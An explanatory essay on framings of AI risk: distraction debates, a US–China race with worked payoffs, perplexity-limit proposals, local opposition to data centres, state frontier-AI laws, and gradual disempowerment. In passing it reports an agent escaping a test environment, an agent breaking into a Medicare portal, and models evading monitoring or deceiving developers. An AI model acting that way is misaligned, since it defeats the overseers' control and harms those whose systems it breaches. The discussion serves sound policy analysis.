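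The EU's AI Act is better evidence, and it is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly covered uses of AI such as hiring, credit and policing. When negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", they kept the rules on those uses. Officials could still spend more time enforcing one set of rules than the other, and nobody seems to have measured that.

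### Crowding out in the other direction

If attention is scarce, talk of present harms could equally crowd out talk of catastrophe. Present harms lead in both public ratings and news coverage, which is consistent with this, but the reason may be that people find those harms more believable. Hoes and Gilardi could test the idea because one of their groups read only about immediate harms, but they report in detail only the effects of the existential headlines.

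SB 1047 is the most suggestive case. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked risks from smaller, specialised ones. He used one set of risks to argue against a law on another. He also feared that the bill would burden California's AI companies, which may have been his stronger reason.

Campaigners could also crowd out talk of extinction on purpose. FrameWorks already recommends leaving extinction out, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) favours messages about nearer harms such as lost jobs. If everyone who wanted AI regulated took that advice, voters would hear less about catastrophe even if campaigners thought it likely.

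The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society that can't agree on basic facts would handle a pandemic badly. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers, argue in their TIME essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with present problems could help prevent extinction. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, people who had read about existential threats also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, though the third study found a weaker effect.

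Whether talk of extinction should count as a distraction depends on how likely extinction is, just as a fire alarm that interrupts work isn't a distraction if the building is on fire. *Nature and the machines* accuses the journal of a serious failure of judgement for not considering the consequences of being wrong. But mistaken warnings would also do harm, by drawing attention away from people whom biased or careless systems are already hurting.

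More evidence could narrow this disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and much less over values or current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how soon very capable systems will arrive (the capability premise) and whether people could recover from a failure (the irreversibility premise).

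## A race between nations: AI as a matter of security

*Nature* objected to talk of doomsday partly because governments that expect AI to be all-powerful will compete to have it. By 2023, governments had already been competing for about six years. Officials who describe AI as a race between nations worry that another country might get the most powerful systems first. They blame that country for the danger, and they want to build faster and stop it from catching up.

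### From national strategies to "Winning the Race"

Canada launched the first national AI strategy in March 2017, with money to train researchers and keep them in the country. In July, China's State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

American policymakers gradually adopted the language of a race between nations. In 2019 Donald Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI, and in 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme would aim to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as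 well as people. Dario Amodei had recently proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI.

In July 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race* and compared the contest to the space race. By then Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of the government institutes that test AI models, and Britain had replaced it with "security".

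Trump answered the extinction warnings of September 2026 by pointing to the race with China. Five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, he called the end of humanity one of the "things that won't happen". *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that he put the American lead over China at about a year and treated it as the main argument against heavy regulation. The following week he promised to speed up work on "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He also wanted to rename AI "super intelligence", and Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* connects this campaign with an executive order from the same month. When Amodei again called for a slowdown and outside audits, Trump dismissed the concerns as a "hoax", according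 to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*.

Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains why the security argument is so useful to the administration. Once officials treat American primacy as a national security requirement, they can oppose any slowdown in American AI as dangerous in itself.

### Who talks about a race

Daniel Stone has studied which speakers use this language. In a talk published as *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024), he describes sorting 300,000 words about AI from the EU, the UK and the US by metaphor. Much of the material came from committee hearings, where politicians, officials, companies, campaigners and academics all speak on the same subject. To include the public, he used social media comments on those hearings.

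Four frames dominated. Civil servants talked about a journey, with steps, paths and milestones but often no destination. Industry speakers talked about a race, a narrower version of the journey that adds a prize and rivals. Campaigners, academics, legislators and the public often used the language of war. Presidents and prime ministers often used the language of building, with its foundations and blueprints.

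Industry speakers were far more consistent than the campaigners and academics, who mixed many metaphors. Stone thinks the industry chose its language deliberately. In the race frame, everyone wants the prize and the contest has already started, so rules exist to keep it fair. The frame leaves out the question of whether to race at all and treats the public as cheering spectators. Stone also thinks legislators hear much the same message from officials and companies, although only the companies have specified a goal.

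His own example, taken from Amodei's testimony to the US Senate, complicates this a little. Amodei mentioned companies that "race to be the first" and rivals "not likely to slow down anytime soon", and asked for testing at regular checkpoints. This is close to a plain statement of the competition premise, and the race is between companies. A speaker can use the race metaphor to warn about a race as well as to recommend winning one.

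Stone argues that campaigners who use the war frame end up building support for the industry they wanted to restrain. A war needs an enemy and a condition for victory, and campaigners rarely supply either. They may blame Mark Zuckerberg, big companies or AI itself, but most people don't consider any of these wicked enough to justify a war. The public therefore settles on a foreign state as the enemy and concludes that it needs a national champion.

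The evidence for this last step is thin. The talk gives no counts for each group. A collection of texts can show which metaphors people use, but not how they came to suspect China, and politicians had been naming China directly for years. Stone cites an American experiment as evidence that metaphors change minds. Participants read identical crime statistics, and those who saw crime described as a beast favoured police and prisons more than those who saw it described as a virus. A follow-up by Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect.

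### What happens to the five premises

People who frame AI as a race between nations fully accept the capability premise, because a Manhattan Project for AI would make sense only if it could produce much more than a slightly better chatbot. The most ambitious supporters of this framing expect what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The post *counter considerations on ai arms races* objects that those who want the United States to have such an advantage assume American values should prevail.

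Supporters of a race often accept the misuse path too, because they expect hostile states or terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They usually leave out misalignment because, like people who fear the billionaires, they assume that a superintelligence would obey its owners. They expect the rival government, rather than the AI, to seek power, and they see losing the race as the irreversible mistake.

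Competition is a premise of both the existential-risk argument and the race framing, but it is a cause of danger in the first and a reason to go faster in the second. The right conclusion depends on what the competitors stand to gain and lose, as a small example with invented payoffs shows.

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race or to hold back until they can show that their systems are under control. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits and get 3 each. If both race, they spend a great deal, threaten each other and get 1 each. An uncontrolled system would leave each with −10, whoever built it.

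| What the states do | Payoffs if racing cannot lead to loss of control | Average payoffs if the risk is 10% with one racer and 15% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.6 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −0.65 each |

If there is no risk of losing control, racing is the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the other state does. A state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a government that believes it is in one will find appeals for restraint naive.

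The answer changes if both states believe that an uncontrolled system would harm the winner too. Call the risk from a single racer q. Racing against a state that holds back is then worthwhile only if

4(1 − q) − 10q > 3

so q has to be below 1/14, or about 7%. At 10%, the racer averages 2.6 and would have done better to hold back as well. But against a state that is already racing, joining in is still slightly less bad, at −0.65 instead of −1. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does.

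*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence implies a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race assume, a race to build it risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. A state that puts its own survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint, if it can trust the other side.

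How much trust a state needs depends on how bad it would be to lose. With the payoffs above, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 47% likely to do the same. If it considers losing to its rival as bad as an uncontrolled system, so that losing also counts as −10, it should hold back only if it is more than 96% sure that the other will too. Two governments could therefore agree about the technical risk and still disagree about racing because one of them fears its rival more.

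Both states also have to believe in the danger. A state that puts the risk at zero will race regardless. If the other state sees this, its best choice is to race too, unless it thinks the chance of losing control when both race is above about 18%. So when Trump says that extinction won't happen, he gives Chinese officials a reason to race even if they disagree with him.

### Race talk as a hazard

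In the example, a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, which it judges partly from speeches. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about this before most of these policies existed. They argued that both an actual race and the story that there is one carry risks, such as encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and making conflict more likely. They asked researchers to help describe AI in ways that would encourage cooperation instead.

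The Cold War shows that a false story can start a race. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States, but the American build-up went ahead. A race can also continue after the rival drops out. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but when the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building one and left the project, nearly all his colleagues stayed.

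It is harder to say how far events since 2018 have proved Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh right. Some evidence suggests that AI companies cut corners, but commercial rivalry explains much of this. The Raines' lawyers, for example, said that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to beat Google. Talk of a race has had a clearer effect on law. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at curbing state AI laws, citing the need to stay ahead. Even that effect has been limited, though. Mills reports that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were still proceeding with their laws in September 2026.

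Race talk has not stopped the two governments from negotiating, either. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said the next day that they were going to do "joint guardrails" for AI. But China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. Trump, who had called safety concerns a hoax that autumn, now said of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

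### Security as a reason for limits

National security also gives governments a reason to agree on limits, as it did with nuclear weapons. AI companies started to make this case in the autumn of 2026. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed international standards, common measurements and shared reporting of incidents. One of its headings was "The United States should lead", so the company still framed its call for cooperation partly as a competition between nations.

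In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an actual yardstick, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better models score lower. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to let their models score below a certain level until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do.

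Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November. In their version, the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They also said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. But as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

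Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's figures for loss (the logarithm of perplexity), offered to work on shared measures, and gave three reasons why a limit on loss alone would work badly.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss measures only pretraining. Companies then train the model further by rewarding it for good answers, and loss doesn't capture the improvement. The Chinese outlet Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技), in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

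Kaplan also objects that, with almost no effort, companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably be poor at predicting ordinary English. Companies could also respond by putting more effort into the later, reward-based stage of training, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

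Kaplan would therefore also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project consider a perplexity limit good but weaker than other proposals for slowing AI development, and would accept it as one part of a larger system.

All of them accept the misalignment premise, and a shared limit directly addresses the competition premise, since no company falls behind by obeying it. If the existential-risk argument is right, a limit that every developer kept would help a great deal. The main weakness is that there is no inspector to check that companies keep it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures that outsiders could check from inside a company, including how much of the company's research is done by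 AI and how it divides up its computing power. However, these arrangements don't include any Chinese companies, which are the rivals Trump has in mind.

Chinese official writing had moved in the same direction two weeks before Altman and Brockman's post. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

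In a few lines, Qing Yuan covers capability, misalignment and the possibility of extinction, and comes close to describing power-seeking. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. According to jacquesthibs, some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely. The passage was at least deliberate, because *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) reprinted it unchanged on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

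Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. The essay accuses "individual countries" of stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. The two wary states in the example above do need more trust. But neither government would learn what the other's laboratories were training by cooperating on flood warnings. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, one of the leading ones, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

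### Why a government might still race

A government can choose to race without being reckless. If superintelligence is coming whatever any one country does, it matters who builds it, and a dictatorship that controlled it might never lose power. Toby Ord would count such permanent rule as an existential catastrophe in itself.

A government also has good reason to doubt a rival's promises. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, whose existence Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. That treaty had no inspectors, and treaties with them have worked better. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's compliance. But the agreement collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

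AI is harder to inspect than a missile. The expert papers collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) conclude that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. People usually hope that inspectors could watch for the huge data centres that train the best models. But according to Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. California's law on frontier AI applies only to models above that number, so a treaty with the same threshold would have missed them. Kaplan still thinks computing power is probably the most important resource in AI research, so inspectors could still monitor it.

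The best argument for racing is that, because losing control of AI is a danger, a country needs a large enough lead to stop and check its systems without falling behind its rival. Trump estimates that the United States leads China by about a year. Paul Christiano called for a pause so that laboratories could protect their training algorithms from theft, and such a pause might use up that whole lead. But a rival could steal unprotected algorithms and wipe out much of the lead anyway, so even an official who cares only about beating China has a reason to want them protected.

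## Jobs, children and data centres: AI risk in daily life

A country that wants to win a race in AI needs data centres, and nearby residents may object to them. People can have firm views about a large, noisy building near their homes even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

In this framing, the risks of AI are harms people can picture in their own lives, such as a lost job, a child who confides in a chatbot, or a higher electricity bill. People who use it usually blame a company and ask for something specific, like an age limit or a refusal of planning permission. Some people who worry mainly about extinction also want to use this framing, because they hope anger about these harms will lead to rules that also reduce the risk of extinction.

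### Harms close to home

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports on a survey that asked 1,320 US citizens in June and July 2026 how AI would affect 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm. The share expecting harm exceeded the share expecting benefit by 50 percentage points for children's safety online and by 46 points for jobs.

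A speaker who warns about lost jobs assumes a modest version of the capability premise, since an employer can replace an accountant only with a system that can do accounts. Blame is harder to assign. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. American unemployment was only 4.2% at the time, which suggests that people worried about respect and being replaceable as well as about having a job.

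The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths drew attention to the danger to children, but many parents were already uneasy. In a five-country survey from June 2025, two months before the Raines sued OpenAI, 69% of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

A data centre is easier to fight than a chatbot or a change in the labour market, because it is built in a specific place and the local council can often refuse permission.

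### Opposition to data centres

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area in March 2026, and 48% strongly opposed one. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power station. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reported a similar result from a later poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition, probably because it let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, but the share opposed rose from 49% to 61% in about four months.

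Gallup also asked opponents for their reasons. Half mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy at 18% each. Others mentioned pollution and noise, traffic, or higher bills. Far fewer mentioned concern about AI itself.

Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, reports that by early November a University of Virginia laboratory had found more than 300 temporary local bans on data centres in force across 45 states. The laboratory counted 73 new bans in June and 28 in September. The bans most often last a year, and many of the places that passed them had no project to stop. The mayor of Boise, Idaho, talked of "pulling the emergency brake" although nobody had applied to build a very large data centre there.

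New York adopted the first statewide data centre moratorium in July. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) explains that it covers sites that draw 50 megawatts or more and can last up to a year. Texas has also paused permits for large sites, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that governors and state legislators were generally hesitant to follow New York.

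Voters were less hesitant. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter control. Hunter counts 34 proposals to restrict data centres, of which 33 passed. The other 13 would have helped data centres, and all of them failed, with an average of about 20% of the vote. These places are not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have already organised.

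Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 in the following quarter, worth $68 billion. The totals combine projects that were cancelled with projects that only started late. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the delays and cancellations as real but "not the whole story".

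### The case for starting with nearby harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want to turn this kind of energy into AI policy. They begin by noting that most people say they want AI regulated but rank it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When an issue ranks that low, they argue, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not raised AI's rank. First, people who are reminded of death tend to push the thought away and cling to what they already believe. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every month reaches 4,096 after a year, but someone who extended the first month's growth in a straight line would expect 13. Third, people engage more easily with information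 they can relate to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred all this from work on other subjects. The claim about death is the weakest, because in 2022 a project involving 21 laboratories failed to reproduce a well-known experiment on how reminders of death affect people's beliefs. Fear of nuclear war also brought huge crowds onto the streets in the early 1980s. The researchers reply that the danger was not abstract to many people then, because they remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Their own message test, in which messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst, is more direct evidence.

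They expect concern to turn into what they call "policy demand". Different groups press politicians about different harms, and the politicians respond with measures that cover more than any single harm. In this way, worries about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies became a single issue, "the environment". Outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could similarly lead to testing before release, independent audits, liability and transparency, all of which might also help against a misaligned system.

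Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Act, which became law in 2023. It covers much more than her case, including fraud and terrorism, and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Act stayed in force despite a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, and in 2026 ministers moved to bring more AI chatbots under it.

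But the Act has grown to cover harms of the same general kind, caused by what people encounter online. It doesn't require developers to show that they can control their models. In July 2024, the British government promised a law on the most powerful models, but the bill stalled, even though Parliament had already spent years on child safety.

The American drug law of 1938 supports the strategy better, since one poisonous medicine led to a safety rule for all new drugs. That worked because the same test would detect both the first poison and later ones. But a test of whether a chatbot encourages suicide would not detect an agent that breaks into servers.

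The growth of opposition to data centres in 2026 is a small test of whether concern spreads. If it does, demand for AI regulation should have risen too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that this demand stayed at about 68% while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points. Heavy users of AI were also nearly as opposed to a local data centre as people who never used it (60% and 64%), though they were much less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. This is weak evidence against the strategy, because four months is a short time and Trippenbach and colleagues expect a change in how high people rank AI, which is different from how many want it regulated.

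### How the strategy could go wrong

A campaign might get what it asked for without reducing the risk from AI. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about shallow age limits and symbolic bans that calm the public but give no regulator new powers. The same could happen with data centres. A developer can reuse its cooling water, build its own power station and muffle the fans. That would remove most of the reasons people gave Gallup for opposing data centres without making the models any safer.

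Campaigners who fear extinction but talk to voters about water bills also risk being dishonest. They can reasonably join neighbours who object to noise if they object to it too, but they are manipulating people if they exaggerate the noise or present votes against it as support for something else. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Senator Sanders called the data centre votes an "unmistakable message" in a December 2026 speech demanding a ban on superintelligence. Sanders talked openly about extinction in the same speech, but most of the voters had answered a question about building in their town.

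Companies could use any hint of a hidden motive to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic, a reaction that Trippenbach and colleagues also anticipate.

Opposition could split along party lines, too. Annenberg found majorities against local data centres among both Democrats (69%) and Republicans (54%), but Gallup found that Democrats were much more likely to be strongly opposed (56%, compared with 39% of Republicans). Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) points out that Democrats have led most of the federal campaigns, although voters in Republican areas have acted as well. In Festus, Missouri, they removed every incumbent from the city council, largely for approving a $6 billion project. Donald Trump has since said that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". If Republican voters come to agree with him, campaigners who tied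 AI safety to opposition to data centres could lose support on both issues.

### Which rules would constrain a misaligned system

The table compares the rules campaigners ask for with the main requirements of three state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027.

| Remedy | What it changes | Would it constrain a misaligned system? |
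|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Who may talk to a system | No |
| Local data centre moratoria | Where companies build, and when | Barely, since they can build elsewhere |
| Job protections | How fast employers replace people | Not directly |
| Incident reporting (all three states) | How soon officials hear of a failure | Only if the failure leaves time to respond |
| Published safety frameworks (all three states) | What a company has promised to do | As far as the company's own promises go |
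| Independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Whether outsiders check those promises | Somewhat: auditors could find a problem, but the company would still have to act |

Of the local remedies, a data centre moratorium looks the most useful, because training a powerful model takes a lot of computing power. But a site too small for New York's rule can still do a great deal. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so a site just under 50 megawatts could run about 35,000 of them. If each carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take

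10²⁶ / (35,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.1 million seconds

or about 12 weeks.

A national moratorium, such as the one Sanders proposes in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would do more. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress has met a long list of conditions. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release, and Congress would have to protect jobs, keep data centres from raising people's electricity bills and let communities reject them. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, which partly addresses the competition premise, though not for countries that make their own chips.

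Sanders deliberately combines the everyday framing with the warning of extinction. His bill lists "the future of humanity" beside the well-being of working families, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes people out. The other sponsor, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, refers to the "existential harm AI poses to our society" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026).

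If the existential-risk argument is right, the moratorium would leave some of the danger in place. It would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training models on the computers they already had. The approval rule covers products before release, so it would miss a system that a company used only internally. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar addresses the risk more directly. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill had little chance of passing in that Congress.

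State laws already cover some models that companies use internally, which consumer law mostly misses. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the framework has to cover these models, including the danger that one gets around human oversight. But each company sets its own limits, and the state can't penalise it for setting weak ones, only for failing to keep to them. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing is exempt.

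New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in New York. OpenAI's staff had recorded the Medicare breach at least 29 days before they emailed Australian officials, and a similar rule would have cut that to 15 days or to three. But a reporting deadline doesn't start until somebody notices the breach, and the staff recorded this one up to 55 days after the agent broke into the portal. It is also unclear whether the breach would have counted as a critical incident. In California, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, though a separate category covers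 some models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

Illinois adds the most useful requirement, an annual independent audit. An auditor could have asked why it took so long to review the agent's actions. But developers release new models every few months, and a misaligned system might cause harm before the next audit.

None of the three laws grew out of anger about chatbots or data centres. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, had also written the bill on catastrophic risk that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 and a separate law on companion chatbots within weeks of each other. The chatbot law requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children to take breaks, but it does not address loss of control. Public worry about children may have made legislators more willing to vote for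 both laws, but campaigners got SB 53 by asking for a law on catastrophic risk.

### Harms that add up

Trippenbach and colleagues treat everyday harms as a way of getting people to act on a different danger, existential risk. Other writers argue that everyday harms could themselves grow into an existential catastrophe.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the second, AI causes many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure infrastructure and economic upheaval. A healthy society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken its institutions and people's trust in one another until a shock it would once have withstood, such as a cyberattack on power grids, causes a collapse.

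Some invented numbers show why the erosion matters. Suppose a severe shock has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and a healthy society has a 1% chance of collapsing when one does. Over a century, the risk of collapse is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

If erosion raises the chance of collapsing after a shock to 20%, the risk over the century becomes

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.20)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

even though the shocks are no more frequent and AI causes none of them.

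Kasirzadeh's argument depends on damage building up faster than people repair it, and people repair a good deal. After the bank failures of the 1930s, the US government began insuring deposits, which largely ended panicked withdrawals by ordinary savers. Even a collapse would be existential only if it were permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but European civilisation recovered. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because almost any harm from AI could count as a contribution to some future collapse.

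### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors make a more specific argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

- AI becomes able to do nearly every job as well as people can, and more cheaply. Companies that keep human staff lose business to companies that don't.
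- Wages shrink as a share of income. People have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what they want.
- Governments come to rely on AI companies for revenue, and on AI systems for their offices, police and armies. Strikes and protests lose their force.
- AI produces more of the news, art and companionship that shape people's opinions, so public opinion becomes a weaker check on anyone.
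- Whoever gains wealth and influence from these changes uses them to change laws and culture, which speeds up the process. When most people finally object, they have no means of making anyone listen.

The step from economic to political influence is the least obvious, but it has some historical support. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, most of it from people's work, so the government has a strong interest in a population that is healthy, educated and willing to pay. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed within days, partly because officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that obedient machines would have carried out.

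Neither argument needs the whole chain of premises in the original case.

| Premise | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Much weaker: ordinary systems in wide use are enough | Weaker: AI has to replace most workers, but need not become superintelligent |
| Misalignment | Unnecessary, though unreliable systems add to the damage | Applied to society: institutions stop serving people even if every AI obeys its owner |
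| Power-seeking | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, because people hand the power over |
| Irreversibility | Only after the collapse, and only if nobody recovers | Essential: people lose the means of reversing the change |
| Competition | A contributing cause | Essential: anyone who holds back falls behind |

Solving alignment completely would therefore remove the danger of a rogue superintelligence but could leave the one Kulveit and co-authors describe. Perfectly obedient systems might even bring it about sooner, since employers would trust them with more work.

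Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the first step, because they expect people to move into supervising AI. Other objections accept that step. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence, because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, and the state saved much of the money in a fund for its citizens, so people who owned shares in AI could perhaps live well without wages. Kulveit and co-authors can answer that votes and property rights depend on institutions that still need people, and that nobody has seen how long these rights last once institutions no longer need people. Norway was also a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

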